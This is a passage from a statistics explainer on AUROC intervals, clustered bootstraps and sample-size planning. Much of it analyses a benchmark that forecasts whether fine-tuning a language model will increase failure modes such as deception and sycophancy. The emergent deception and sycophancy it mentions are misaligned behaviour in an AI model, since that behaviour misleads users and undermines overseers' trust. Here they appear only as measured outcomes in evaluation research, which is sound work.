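| symmetric | 0.799 to 1.001 | 0.745 to 0.857 |
| logit | 0.746 to 0.965 | 0.739 to 0.851 |
| modified Wald | 0.791 to 1.009 | 0.757 to 0.845 |

Kottas and colleagues tested ten types of interval on simulated, normally distributed scores, with up to 10,000 datasets per setting. With 40 items split equally between the classes and a true AUROC of 0.9, the 95 percent intervals from three common methods had low coverage, at 88 percent for Bamber's method, 89 percent for the symmetric Mann–Whitney interval (an option in the statistics package SAS), and 90 percent for a method that fits a normal distribution to each class. The logit interval's coverage was about 95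 percent with 100 or 200 items and up to 96 percent with 40. It could not be computed for 14 of the 10,000 datasets in the hardest setting because the scores separated the classes perfectly.

The modified Wald interval did nearly as well when the classes were equal in size, but it quickly got worse as they became uneven. These comparisons use the median coverage over the different sample sizes and AUROCs.

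| ratio of positives to negatives | logit | modified Wald | modified Wald with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 95% | 95% | 96% |
| 1:2 | 95% | 93% | 94% |
| 1:9 | slightly below 95% | 76% | 78% |

An interval that uses only the total number of items, such as the modified Wald interval, treats 10 positives and 90 negatives as if there were 50 of each. With 95 positives and 331 negatives, the modified Wald interval is about three quarters as wide as the logit interval and probably too narrow.

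When the positives' scores had half the variance of the negatives' scores, the logit interval's median coverage in the study fell to 89 percent. This result is harder to explain, because the interval's standard error doesn't require equal variances, so coverage should in theory have been better, at least in the larger samples. Even so, the logit interval with DeLong's standard error is a sensible default when the classes are uneven, as they usually are for rare behaviours.

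### Comparing two forecasters on the same items

Suppose a second forecaster gets an AUROC of 0.750 on the same 95 positives and 331 negatives. Its shortcut standard error is 0.031 and its symmetric interval runs from 0.689 to 0.811, which overlaps the first forecaster's interval of 0.745 to 0.857. But the same items tend to be hard for both forecasters, so the standard error of the difference has to allow for the covariance of the two AUROCs:

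$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{Var}(A_1)+\text{Var}(A_2)-2\,\text{Cov}(A_1,A_2)}.$$

The covariance is the correlation between the two AUROCs multiplied by both standard errors. The next table shows how much it matters for a difference of 0.051.

| correlation between the AUROCs | standard error of the difference | 95 percent interval for the difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.042 | −0.032 to 0.134 | 0.23 |
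| 0.5 | 0.030 | −0.008 to 0.110 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.019 | 0.014 to 0.088 | 0.007 |

The two separate intervals are the same in every row, so we cannot use their overlap to decide whether the forecasters differ. Overlap is a poor test even for independent sets of items. When two equally wide 95 percent intervals just touch, their estimates are 3.9 standard errors apart, but a gap of 2.8 is already significant at the 5 percent level.

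Hanley and McNeil warned that their tables for comparing two AUROCs applied only to separate sets of cases. Their follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), uses a table to estimate the correlation between two AUROCs measured on the same cases, assuming normally distributed scores. DeLong and colleagues' paired test estimates the covariance from the same shares as before, so it needs no such table.

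The simplest way to do the paired test is to subtract one forecaster's share from the other's for each item. Suppose a second forecaster scores the three positives in the six-item example at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and the three negatives at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Its AUROC is 0.667, which is 0.167 lower than the first forecaster's.

| item | first forecaster's share | second forecaster's share | difference |
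|---|---|---|---|
| positive 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| positive 2 | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| positive 3 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| negative 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| negative 2 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| negative 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

The differences have a sample variance of 0.0278 in each class, so the standard error of the difference in AUROC is $\sqrt{0.0278/3+0.0278/3} = 0.136$. Treating the two AUROCs as independent would give 0.333. Dividing the difference in AUROC by 0.136 gives $z=1.2$, which is below the 1.96 needed for significance. Six items are also far too few for the normal approximation.

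Ignoring a positive covariance makes the test too cautious. MedCalc's *Comparison of ROC Curves*, a software vendor's guide, calls using the same formula for paired and independent samples a methodological error. It also advises reporting the confidence interval for the difference along with the p-value, because a difference of 0.01 can be statistically significant in a large enough study. A bootstrap comparison works as long as each resample uses the same items for both forecasters.

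### Reporting the best of many variants

Developers often try many variants of a forecaster and report the one with the highest AUROC. Even if all the variants are equally good, one will come out on top by luck. If the AUROCs of $K$ equally good variants each have standard error $\sigma$, and every pair has correlation $r$, the best one exceeds the true value by an average of

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-r}\;E_K,$$

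where $E_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent standard normal variables (1.54 for 10 variants and 2.51 for 100). The factor $\sqrt{1-r}$ appears because luck that all variants share cannot help one of them beat the others. With a true AUROC of 0.80 and a standard error of 0.029, the best of 10 variants would average 0.844 if their errors were independent and 0.820 if the correlation were 0.8. The best of 100 would average 0.872 or 0.832. A standard error for the winning variant does not reveal this bias, because its interval is centred on the inflated value.

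Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026, *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*) built a model that predicts tipping points, such as the collapse of an ocean current or the onset of a seizure, and compared it with other methods by AUROC. Each result in one of their tables is the best of roughly 10 to 150 combinations of settings. They estimate that this selection inflates the AUROCs by 0.02 to 0.06 if the combinations are independent, and typically by 0.01 to 0.03 given that they are correlated.

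When Sevinchan and colleagues chose the best settings for each system, instead of one group of settings for all systems, their model's average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.889 and a competing method's rose from 0.613 to 0.682. These gains are not all luck, because some settings suit some systems better. On one system, a different choice of settings raised another competitor's AUROC from 0.273 to 0.959, far more than sampling error could explain. Sevinchan and colleagues describe the gaps between methods as upper bounds on the true gaps, but they also picked the best settings for the competitors, which can make a gap too small.

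Their standard errors also need care. They label them Hanley–McNeil but compute them as $\sqrt{A(1-A)/n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the rarer class. With equal classes and independent items, this gives a larger standard error than the 1982 Hanley–McNeil formula, by about 28 percent at an AUROC of 0.8. But they count each episode once per lead time (how far ahead the model has to predict). For a combustion experiment with 320 episodes, this gives an $n_{\min}$ of 10,800 and a standard error of 0.004. Counting each episode once, the 1982 formula gives 0.025. The right value for an average over lead times is below 0.025, and how far below depends on how closely the results at different lead times are correlated. They call their formula slightly conservative because it ignores that correlation, but ignoring a positive correlation makes a standard error too small.

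When a developer compares several detectors with a preset AUROC, each extra detector adds another chance of a false success. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of detectors, which is safe but makes the intervals wider than necessary when the detectors' results are correlated. Zapf and colleagues use the estimated correlations to narrow the intervals, and recommend a special form of bootstrap for small samples and high AUROCs.

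These wider intervals protect against false claims, but the best-scoring variant's estimated AUROC is still too high. To remove that bias, the developer can choose a variant on one set of items and compute its AUROC on another, though Sevinchan and colleagues say their evaluation software did not allow this. If there are too few items to split once, the developer can repeat the choice within each bootstrap resample and score the chosen variant on the items left out of that resample.

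## Shared items and noisy labels in a forecasting benchmark

Fine-tuning a language model means training it further on a smaller dataset. This can cause bad behaviour that goes well beyond anything in the data, and auditors usually discover it only by testing the finished model. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark for predicting such behaviour before training. Each item combines a model, a dataset and one of 16 failure modes, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will meaningfully increase that failure mode.

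The benchmark has over 5,000 items from 17 models and 32 datasets. Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one fault in one field, such as sycophantic business advice. Six contain ordinary questions and answers on subjects like astronomy and law. The other 16 are samples of two real training corpora, and most of these samples have flawed examples mixed in.

The main forecaster's AUROC is 0.801 on 426 test items. Label noise probably affects that figure less than the small number of models and datasets behind it does.

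### How an item gets its label

Each failure mode has 200 multiple-choice questions, with one misaligned answer among the four options. Chen and colleagues discarded questions on which any of three strong models chose the misaligned answer more than 20 percent of the time. They ask a model each question 20 times at temperature 1, both before and after fine-tuning, so each average rate comes from 4,000 answers.

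An item is positive if it meets two conditions. The first is a p-value below 0.05 on a paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test of the 200 changes in rate, one per question. This test ranks the changes by size, ignoring direction, and checks whether the increases have more of the high ranks than they would if each change were equally likely to go up or down.

The second condition guards against increases that are significant but tiny. Chen and colleagues trained each model on the six ordinary question-and-answer datasets and measured how much the failure mode increased each time. Let $\hat\mu$ be the average of these six increases and $\hat\sigma$ their standard deviation. An item's average rate must rise by more than

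$$\hat\mu + K\hat\sigma,$$

which is the item's floor. $K$ is the smallest multiplier that keeps the false positive rate on held-out harmless datasets at 5 percent or less. Each model has its own $K$.

Six training runs give only a rough estimate of how much a model drifts. If the drift is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the floor has a standard error of about $\sigma\sqrt{1/6+K^2/10}$, which is $0.75\sigma$ for $K=2$.

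The health dataset is both one of the six harmless datasets and a test dataset, so its own increase helps to set the floor it has to exceed. No value in a set of six can be more than $5/\sqrt6 = 2.04$ sample standard deviations above the set's mean, so every health item is necessarily negative for any model with $K$ above 2.04. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the floors from the other five datasets, 8 of the 426 test labels changed, all from negative to positive. The AUROC rose only from 0.797 to 0.799 for a version of the forecaster fitted on slightly less data.

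### The forecaster and its AUROC

The main forecaster uses a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of several numbers into a probability. Here there are four:

- how often the failure mode emerged in the training items
- how coherently the dataset pushes towards that failure mode, as rated by language models that read the data
- the highest such rating the dataset gets for any failure mode
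- how often the model already picks the misaligned answers before fine-tuning.

The test items pair the five most capable models with nine datasets, and none of these models or datasets appear in the training items. Of the 426 items, 95 are positive. Seventeen frontier models that answered from a prompt alone had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. An open model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned for the task reached 0.682, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.785 when its prompt included the same four numbers.

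The published band for the main forecaster runs from 0.774 to 0.827, but it covers only one standard error on each side. Half its width is 0.0265, close to the 0.029 that the Hanley–McNeil shortcut gives for this test set. The 95 percent interval is

$$0.801 \pm 1.96\times0.0265 = 0.749 \text{ to } 0.853,$$

or 0.744 to 0.848 with the logit method. It comes from a bootstrap that resamples the 426 items one at a time.

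### How often the labels flip

To test the labels, Chen and colleagues simulated new answers. For each question, they treated the measured rate $k/20$ as the true rate and drew new counts from a binomial distribution, one for before fine-tuning and one for after. They then reapplied both conditions with the floor fixed, and repeated the process 400 times. They had the necessary data for 417 of the 426 items.

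With 20 samples per question, 2.2 percent of all labels and 5.9 percent of positive labels flipped. That is about 9 labels per simulation, including between 5 and 6 positives. Few labels flip because each depends on averages over thousands of answers. If the model picks the misaligned answer about 3 percent of the time before and after fine-tuning, the standard error of the change is at most 0.4 percentage points.

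Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining flips to four positives with increases below one percentage point, which flipped 32 percent of the time. But four items flipping at that rate produce only 1.3 flips per simulation. If the published percentages are averages over the simulations, about three quarters of the flips among positives must come from other items.

The share of positives rose slightly, from 0.195 with 5 simulated samples per question to 0.229 with 80. Most of that rise happened below 20 samples, the number the benchmark uses.

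Chen and colleagues also scored the same forecasts against labels with a stricter minimum increase.

| label rule | items | positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 426 | 95 | 0.801 |
| increases up to 1 point become negative | 426 | 90 | 0.792 |
| increases up to 2 points become negative | 426 | 81 | 0.828 |
| positives below 1 point removed | 422 | 91 | 0.799 |
| positives below 2 points removed | 413 | 82 | 0.832 |

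They conclude that the smallest positives behave like label noise that the forecaster doesn't capture, but the table suggests otherwise. AUROC is the average share of negatives that each positive outranks, and removing positives leaves the same 331 negatives. The four positives below 1 point must therefore outrank about $(95\times0.801-91\times0.799)/4 = 0.85$ of the negatives on average, which is more than the other positives do. The nine between 1 and 2 points outrank about 0.50, no better than chance. Both groups are small, but the forecaster seems to do poorly on the second, not the first.

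### What simulated answers can and can't show

A simulation based on measured rates can show whether a label is repeatable but not whether it is right, because it starts from the same measurements that produced the label. If an item got a positive label by luck, its measured rate is too high, and the simulated counts will be centred on that rate.

The earlier example of a rare behaviour, with 1,000 items, an average true rate of 0.05, 25 samples per item and a threshold of 0.1, shows how much this can matter. Redrawing the counts from the measured rates flips 11.1 percent of all labels, fairly close to the 12.5 percent that are wrong. But it flips only 26 percent of the positive labels, although 47 percent of them are wrong. The benchmark's 5.9 percent for positives could be too low for the same reason, though its much larger samples should make the gap smaller.

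Simulating more samples doesn't solve this. As the simulated sample grows, its rates approach the original measured rates, so the simulated labels tend to agree with the originals whether or not those were right. The four borderline positives flipped 3.6 percent of the time with 40 simulated samples per question and never with 80, which Chen and colleagues take to mean that more samples confirm the labels. Collecting sixty more real answers per question from each model would properly test the labels.

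The simulation also holds the floor, the 200 questions and the fine-tuned model fixed. Removing one harmless dataset from the floor calculation changed 8 labels, almost as many as redrawing all the answers did. Fine-tuning a model again with a different random seed could change its rates on all 16 failure modes at once.

### Why 426 items are worth fewer

The 426 items come from only 27 combinations of a model and a dataset, each tested on 15 or 16 failure modes. All the items from one combination share a single fine-tuned model. They also share a dataset rating, so if the forecaster misjudges a dataset, it gives inaccurate scores to many items at once. Six of the nine datasets also overlap because they are versions of UltraChat, a corpus of general conversations. Three of those six have sycophantic examples mixed in.

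A bootstrap that resamples items one at a time treats them as 426 separate pieces of evidence, which can make the interval misleadingly narrow. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) tested whether GPT-4o could pick out original paragraphs from O'Reilly Media books among machine-written paraphrases, and whether it did better on books published before its training cutoff. The AUROC for separating paragraphs from older and newer books was 0.63. Resampling the 10,962 paragraphs one at a time gave an interval of 0.62 to 0.65, while resampling the 24 books gave 0.504 to 0.750, about eight times as wide.

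Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their items are not independent. They give clustered results for the regression weights and for a separate test of filtered training data, but no clustered interval for the AUROC. The reported p-values imply that clustering by dataset makes the weights' standard errors roughly 1.3 to 2.9 times as large.

The separate test used Petri, a tool in which one language model holds long conversations with another and a judge scores the behaviour. The test covered 15 failure modes with 100 conversations each. Allowing for clustering by failure mode made the intervals 2.6 to 3.3 times as wide. With these wider intervals, none of the fine-tuned models differed clearly from the original.

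Neither result gives the right factor for the AUROC, but they suggest a plausible range.

| standard error multiplied by | 95 percent interval for the AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.749 to 0.853 |
| 1.5 | 0.723 to 0.879 |
| 2 | 0.697 to 0.905 |
| 3 | 0.645 to 0.957 |

The standard error would have to be 5.8 times as large for the interval to reach 0.5, so the forecaster very probably does better than chance. Its lead over other methods is less certain. Frontier models reached 0.72 to 0.76 when their prompts included the results of weaker models fine-tuned on the same data. Comparing them with the main forecaster would require a paired interval for the difference that also allows for clustering.

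### AUROC within one failure mode

A developer who wants to screen a dataset for sycophancy needs a forecaster that can rank datasets by their risk of causing sycophancy. The overall AUROC mostly measures how well a forecaster ranks cases from different failure modes, because with 16 failure modes, at most about 6 percent of positive-negative pairs involve the same one. A forecaster can rank many of the other pairs correctly just by knowing that some failure modes emerge more often than others.

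Chen and colleagues therefore also calculated the AUROC within each failure mode and within each dataset, and averaged the results over the groups with both positives and negatives.

| information used | overall | within a failure mode | within a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| how often the failure mode emerges | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.824 |
| the above and the model's original rate | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.841 |
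| all four numbers | 0.797 | 0.792 | 0.841 |

Knowing how often each failure mode emerges gives an overall AUROC of 0.713, higher than any of the 17 prompted frontier models, but does not help rank datasets. Reading the data raises the AUROC within a failure mode from 0.700 to 0.792 but does not improve it within a dataset. Three of the four numbers are the same for every model, and Chen and colleagues describe their forecaster as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is.

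The figure of 0.792 has a wide margin of error. An average failure mode has about 6 positives and 21 negatives, so a single AUROC has a standard error of about 0.12 by the Hanley–McNeil approximation. The average of the 16 results would have a standard error of 0.03 if they were independent, but they all come from the same 27 fine-tuned models, so its true standard error is probably larger.

### The spread across random splits

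Chen and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure with 200 random choices of held-out models and datasets. The AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82. If those limits are the 5th and 95th percentiles, as they are in the paper's plot, the standard deviation is about 0.058, more than twice the published standard error.

They attribute the spread to the way particular models react to particular datasets, rather than to noise in the forecaster. In their analysis of the training labels, the dataset accounted for 33 percent of the variance, the model for 19 percent and the failure mode for 8 percent. The remaining 40 percent includes label noise as well as the interaction between model and dataset, so the interaction accounts for at most that much.

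Even if this explanation is right, the spread matters to anyone who wants to use the forecaster on new models and datasets, because these will have their own interactions that nobody knows in advance. Still, 0.058 isn't a standard error for the main result. The forecaster is refit for each random split, the test sets can differ in size from the original, and the splits reuse the same models and datasets.

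Chen and colleagues also used cross-validation, in which every item takes a turn in the test set, and pooled the predictions. This gave an AUROC of 0.801, and the results varied about an eighth as much between repetitions. Most of that stability comes from using all the data every time. The stability shows that the result is repeatable for these 17 models and 32 datasets, but not how it would change with other models or datasets.

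### Resampling whole clusters

The simplest way to allow for clustering is to resample clusters instead of items. For the benchmark, an evaluator could do the following:

1. Draw nine datasets at random from the nine test datasets, with replacement.
2. Include every item from each dataset drawn, and include it twice if the dataset comes up twice.
3. Calculate the AUROC.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the standard deviation, or the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

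The evaluator has to choose what counts as a cluster. Resampling the 27 combinations of model and dataset would treat two models trained on the same data as unrelated, even though the forecaster gives them nearly the same scores. Resampling datasets accounts for this similarity, but not for what a model's items have in common across datasets. The evaluator could also treat the six versions of UltraChat as one cluster, which would leave only four clusters.

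Bootstrap intervals are too narrow when there are few clusters. For an ordinary average over nine equal clusters, a correct interval is about 1.25 times as wide as the bootstrap's. With five clusters, such as the five test models, it is about 1.6 times as wide. Some resamples may also lack one class. Rosenblat and colleagues had only five books from after the cutoff and had to discard 8 of 2,000 resamples for this reason.

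A wrong label on a whole cluster can also badly distort an AUROC. Two of those five books had partly appeared online before the cutoff, so GPT-4o's training data may have included them. Removing one of the two raised an AUROC based on each book's average score from 0.79 to 0.86.

### Obuchowski's clustered variance

Obuchowski published a formula in 1997 that extends DeLong's method to clustered data, and Cleveland Clinic's *ROC analysis of clustered data with R* provides code for it. It uses the same shares as DeLong's method, written here as $v_j$. Each item's pull on the AUROC is

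$$u_j = \frac{v_j-A}{P} \text{ for a positive}, \qquad u_j = \frac{v_j-A}{N} \text{ for a negative}.$$

DeLong's variance is approximately the sum of the squared pulls. For clustered data, the evaluator first adds up the pulls within each cluster and then squares the totals. With $G$ clusters,

$$\text{Var}(A) \approx \frac{G}{G-1}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\Bigl(\sum_{j \in g}u_j\Bigr)^2.$$

Obuchowski's own version has slightly different factors if some clusters contain only one class.

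Clustering can make the standard error smaller as well as larger. Suppose the six items in the earlier example form three clusters, each with one positive and one negative.

| clusters (positive, negative) | total pulls | standard error |
|---|---|---|
| none, all six items independent | | 0.192 |
| (0.9, 0.6), (0.6, 0.3), (0.4, 0.2) | −0.056, 0.056, 0 | 0.096 |
| (0.9, 0.2), (0.6, 0.3), (0.4, 0.6) | 0.111, 0.056, −0.167 | 0.255 |

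In the second row, the cluster with the highest-scoring positive also has the highest-scoring negative, so the good and bad effects on the AUROC partly cancel. In the third row, the forecaster separates the classes well in one cluster and badly in another, and these effects do not cancel.

Both patterns could occur in the benchmark. If the forecaster overrates a dataset that has both positives and negatives, it raises the scores of both, and the effects on AUROC partly cancel. If it overrates a harmless dataset, almost every item is a negative, so little cancels the error. Chen and colleagues found that some datasets cause many failure modes while others cause almost none, so clustering probably makes the standard error larger. Their data and code are public, so someone could calculate the clustered standard error.

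### Allowing for models and datasets together

The benchmark's items share models as well as datasets. Radiology studies have a similar problem when several doctors, called readers, each interpret the same scans. A difficult scan can lower every reader's AUROC, and a poor reader does badly on many scans. According to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, these studies usually have 4 to 10 readers, 25 to 100 cases with disease, and 25 to 100 cases without.

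A common approach, by Obuchowski and Rockette, starts with one AUROC per reader. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters for simulating multireader multicase confidence-of-disease rating* describes it as a model with a random effect for each reader and errors that are correlated because the readers see the same cases. For the average AUROC of $R$ readers on one type of scan, the variance is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 - c}{R} + c,$$

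where $\sigma_R^2$ is the variance between readers, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the error variance of one reader's AUROC, and $c$ the covariance between two readers' errors. Adding readers can't reduce the variance below $c$. Only more cases can do that.

In the benchmark, the five test models would correspond to readers and the datasets to cases. Suppose each model's AUROC had a standard error of 0.06, with no real differences between models and a correlation of 0.8 between their errors. The average over the five models would then have a standard error of 0.055, whereas treating the models as independent would give 0.027.

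Gallas developed another method in 2006, which estimates how the variance depends on the numbers of readers, positive cases and negative cases. The University of Arizona's *OneShot MRMC* implements it. An evaluator who has separated these sources of variance can also use the estimates to help plan a larger study.

Neither method fits the benchmark exactly. A scan shows a diseased patient no matter who reads it, but a dataset can cause sycophancy in one model and not in another. The benchmark also has only 27 of the 45 possible combinations of model and dataset. A more flexible method is to apply the clustered formula three times:

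$$\text{Var} \approx V_{\text{model}} + V_{\text{dataset}} - V_{\text{combination}}.$$

The first two terms allow for items that share a model and items that share a dataset. Items that share both are counted in both terms, so the third term subtracts the duplicate. If the three standard errors were 0.04, 0.05 and 0.035, the combined standard error would be $\sqrt{0.0016+0.0025-0.0012}=0.054$. With five models, the first term would be a very rough estimate.

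### Redrawing the answers as well

None of these methods redraws the model's answers, so they may seem to leave out label noise. A two-stage bootstrap adds this noise explicitly. The evaluator first resamples the clusters, then draws a new count for every question from its measured rate, reapplies the labelling rule and calculates the AUROC.

This can count the same noise twice. The original labels already contain sampling noise, which differs from item to item, so resampling the items or clusters already reflects it. The average rate in the running example makes this easy to see. If the true rates are evenly spread, the measured rates have a variance of

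$$\text{Var}(k/n) = \frac1{12}+\frac{1}{6n}.$$

Resampling items already includes this whole variance. Redrawing the counts as well adds the second term, about $\frac{1}{6n}$, a second time, which makes the standard error 4 percent too large with 21 samples per item and 11 percent too large with 5.

For AUROC, the extra noise also lowers the centre of the bootstrap distribution. In the running example, the forecaster who knows every true rate gets an AUROC of 0.978 against the noisy labels. After another round of noise, the average falls to about 0.96. A percentile interval from these values would be too low as well as too wide.

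Resampling the clusters without changing their labels is usually a better way to estimate the total uncertainty. Redrawing the counts without resampling helps estimate how much the AUROC would change if someone retested the same items. Even then, the results describe repeatability only around the measured rates.

A two-stage bootstrap is more useful when clusters share measurement noise. The benchmark reuses the original model's answers on a failure mode for every dataset used to fine-tune that model, so an error in those answers can affect labels in several dataset clusters. Resampling datasets alone would miss this error. In each bootstrap replicate, the evaluator should redraw the answers once per model and failure mode, use the resulting counts for all the datasets, and recalculate the floor.

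### The original model's rate in both score and label

The model's rate before fine-tuning is one of the forecaster's four numbers, and the label depends on the increase over that same rate. Sampling noise in the rate can therefore create a relationship between the score and the label, as happens when a detector uses the labelling samples. Here, a rate that is too high by chance makes the increase look smaller.

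Chen and colleagues found that, within a failure mode, the items that became positive tended to start from slightly lower rates. They call this largely mechanical, because a higher starting point leaves a smaller measured gain. That explanation applies to only one of the two conditions, assuming that they measured each original model once and used the result for all its fine-tuned versions. The floor comes from increases over the same starting rate. If $r$ is the rate after fine-tuning, $r_0$ the original rate and $\bar r_{\text{harmless}}$ the average rate after harmless fine-tuning, the second condition is

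$$r-r_0 > (\bar r_{\text{harmless}}-r_0)+K\hat\sigma.$$

The original rate cancels out, so noise in it can affect the label only through the Wilcoxon test, which most of the clear positives would pass anyway.

The effect on the AUROC is probably small. Removing the original rate from the forecaster lowers its AUROC from 0.797 to 0.782, and some of that difference may reflect real information about the models. An evaluator could remove the shared noise by asking the original model all the questions another 20 times and using the new answers only for the forecast. This would take 4,000 more answers per model and failure mode, but no more fine-tuning.

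## How many items and how many samples per item

An evaluator with a limited budget can take more samples per item, which makes the labels more reliable, or add more items, which makes the AUROC more precise. The best split depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate and on how much a new item costs.

### Samples for a reliable label

Let $d$ be the distance between an item's true rate and the threshold. The label flips if the sampling error exceeds $d$ in the wrong direction. To keep that risk at 5 percent, $d$ has to equal 1.645 standard errors:

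$$d = z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}, \qquad z=1.645.$$

The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only errors in one direction can flip the label.

| distance from threshold | samples, $t=0.5$ | samples, $t=0.05$, rate above | samples, $t=0.05$, rate below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 17 | 13 | |
| 0.10 | 68 | 35 | |
| 0.05 | 270 | 97 | |
| 0.02 | 1,690 | 440 | 200 |

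The column for $t=0.5$ uses 0.25, the largest possible value of $p(1-p)$. The other columns use the item's own rate, which matters when the threshold is low. For an item with a true rate of 0.10, putting the threshold's rate of 0.05 into the formula would give 51 samples, but the exact flip risk is 11 percent with 50 samples and 4.7 percent with 90.

As an item's distance $d$ from the threshold approaches zero, the required number of samples $n$ grows without limit. An item exactly at the threshold gets a positive label about half the time, however many samples the evaluator takes. More samples only narrow the range around the threshold where labels are unreliable. In the running example, about 34 percent of prompts have a flip risk above 5 percent with 21 samples, and about 18 percent do with 85. The evaluator therefore has to decide the smallest distance that matters before choosing $n$.

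In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) studied mathematics problems used to train a small language model. They counted a problem as hard if the model solves it at most 10 percent of the time. They measured the agreement between two sets of hard problems by dividing the number of problems in both sets by the number in at least one. With 8 to 16 responses per problem, the agreement was only 0.63 to 0.73. They project that reaching 0.90 would take 242 responses per problem.

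Most of the disagreement came from sampling. Two evaluations of the same model with 32 responses per problem had an agreement of 0.80, while separately trained copies had 0.75. With 128 responses per problem, agreement between two evaluations of the same model rose to 0.88.

Combining labels from several small batches is less reliable than labelling one larger sample. Suppose an evaluator draws five batches of 8 responses and calls a problem hard only if its measured rate is at most 0.1 in every batch. A problem with a true rate of 0.05 is then labelled hard only if all 40 responses are wrong, which happens 13 percent of the time. If the evaluator pools the 40 responses and applies the threshold once, the problem is correctly labelled hard 95 percent of the time. Chakma and colleagues compared rules for combining five training runs and found that one rule selected 74 of 292 candidate problems,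 while another selected 228.

### Items for a precise AUROC

The Hanley–McNeil formula also gives the number of items needed for a chosen standard error. At an AUROC of 0.8, 100 positives and 100 negatives give a standard error of 0.031, and 200 of each give 0.022.

For a comparison, the evaluator also has to choose the power. A study has an 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference at the 5 percent level if the true difference is 2.8 (1.96 + 0.84) times the standard error of the estimated difference. The table gives the total number of independent items, assuming correct labels.

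| aim | 50% positive | 10% positive |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of 0.8 with standard error 0.031 | 200 | 750 |
| AUROC of 0.8 with standard error 0.022 | 400 | 1,500 |
| detect 0.80 against 0.75, correlation 0 | 1,350 | 5,000 |
| detect 0.80 against 0.75, correlation 0.5 | 680 | 2,500 |
| detect 0.80 against 0.75, correlation 0.8 | 280 | 1,000 |

The correlation is between the two forecasters' AUROCs on the same items. The figures for 10 percent positives are conservative. If scores were normally distributed with equal variance, the figure in the first row would be about 530 items instead of 750.

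The 426 test items in the misalignment benchmark would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.05 if they were independent and the correlation were 0.8. The main forecaster beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the same four numbers in its prompt, by only 0.016. Detecting a difference that small would take roughly 4,500 independent items.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose that the evaluator can afford $B$ samples in total, and that a new item costs nothing beyond its samples. With $m$ items and $n$ samples per item, $B=mn$. The AUROC has a variance of $c/m$, and label noise lowers it by about $g/n$ if the scores change gradually with the true rate. The expected squared error is the variance plus the squared bias:

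$$\frac{c}{m}+\frac{g^2}{n^2} = \frac{cn}{B}+\frac{g^2}{n^2}.$$

The error is smallest where the derivative with respect to $n$ is zero:

$$\frac{c}{B}-\frac{2g^2}{n^3}=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n^3=\frac{2g^2B}{c}.$$

Gordy and Juneja (2008) derived this rule in *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement* to estimate how often a portfolio's loss would exceed a limit. Their items were market scenarios. If the budget becomes eight times as large, the rule doubles the samples per item and quadruples the items.

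For AUROC, suppose the budget is 4,200 samples, as in the running example, with $c=0.2$ and $g=0.3$. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives this $c$ for an AUROC of 0.8 with half the items positive. This $g$ is about right for the running example if the forecaster's scores are the true rates plus normally distributed errors large enough to lower the AUROC to 0.8. The rule then gives $n^3=3{,}780$, or between 15 and 16 samples per item.

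| samples per item | items | standard error | bias | total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 600 | 0.018 | 0.043 | 0.047 |
| 15 | 280 | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| 21 | 200 | 0.032 | 0.014 | 0.035 |
| 51 | 82 | 0.049 | 0.006 | 0.050 |

With 11 to 25 samples per item, the total error (the square root of the expected squared error) stays within about 10 percent of its minimum, so the evaluator doesn't need precise values of $c$ and $g$.

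Estimating the prevalence of a rare behaviour can require a very different split between items and samples per item. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.1 and a true prevalence of 13.5 percent, $c$ is about 0.117 and $g$ is about 1.43. For a total of 25,000 samples, the rule gives 96 samples per item on about 260 items. The original design of 25 samples on each of 1,000 items has a total error of 4.1 percentage points, and nearly all of that is bias. Taking 105 samples on each of 238 items reduces the error to 2.6 points.

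### Comparing forecasters

When two forecasters are scored against the same labels, part of the bias cancels in the difference between their AUROCs. Under the same assumptions about scores, true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.75 are underestimated by about $0.32/n$ and $0.26/n$, so the bias in the difference is $0.06/n$. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance constant for the difference is about 0.09. The rule gives $n^3=336$, or 7 samples on each of 600 items. The expected difference is 3.4 standard errors with this design and 2.2 with 21 samples on each of 200 items.

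This doesn't apply to every pair of forecasters. If one forecaster's only information is which side of the threshold each item is on, its loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, and label noise can reverse the ranking. The evaluator then needs more samples per item, or items farther from the threshold.

Research on human ratings, where each rating corresponds to a sample, gives conflicting advice on the trade-off between more items and more samples per item. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), one rating per document gave more stable results than two ratings each on half as many documents. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, for a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item can make a comparison of two AI models more reproducible.

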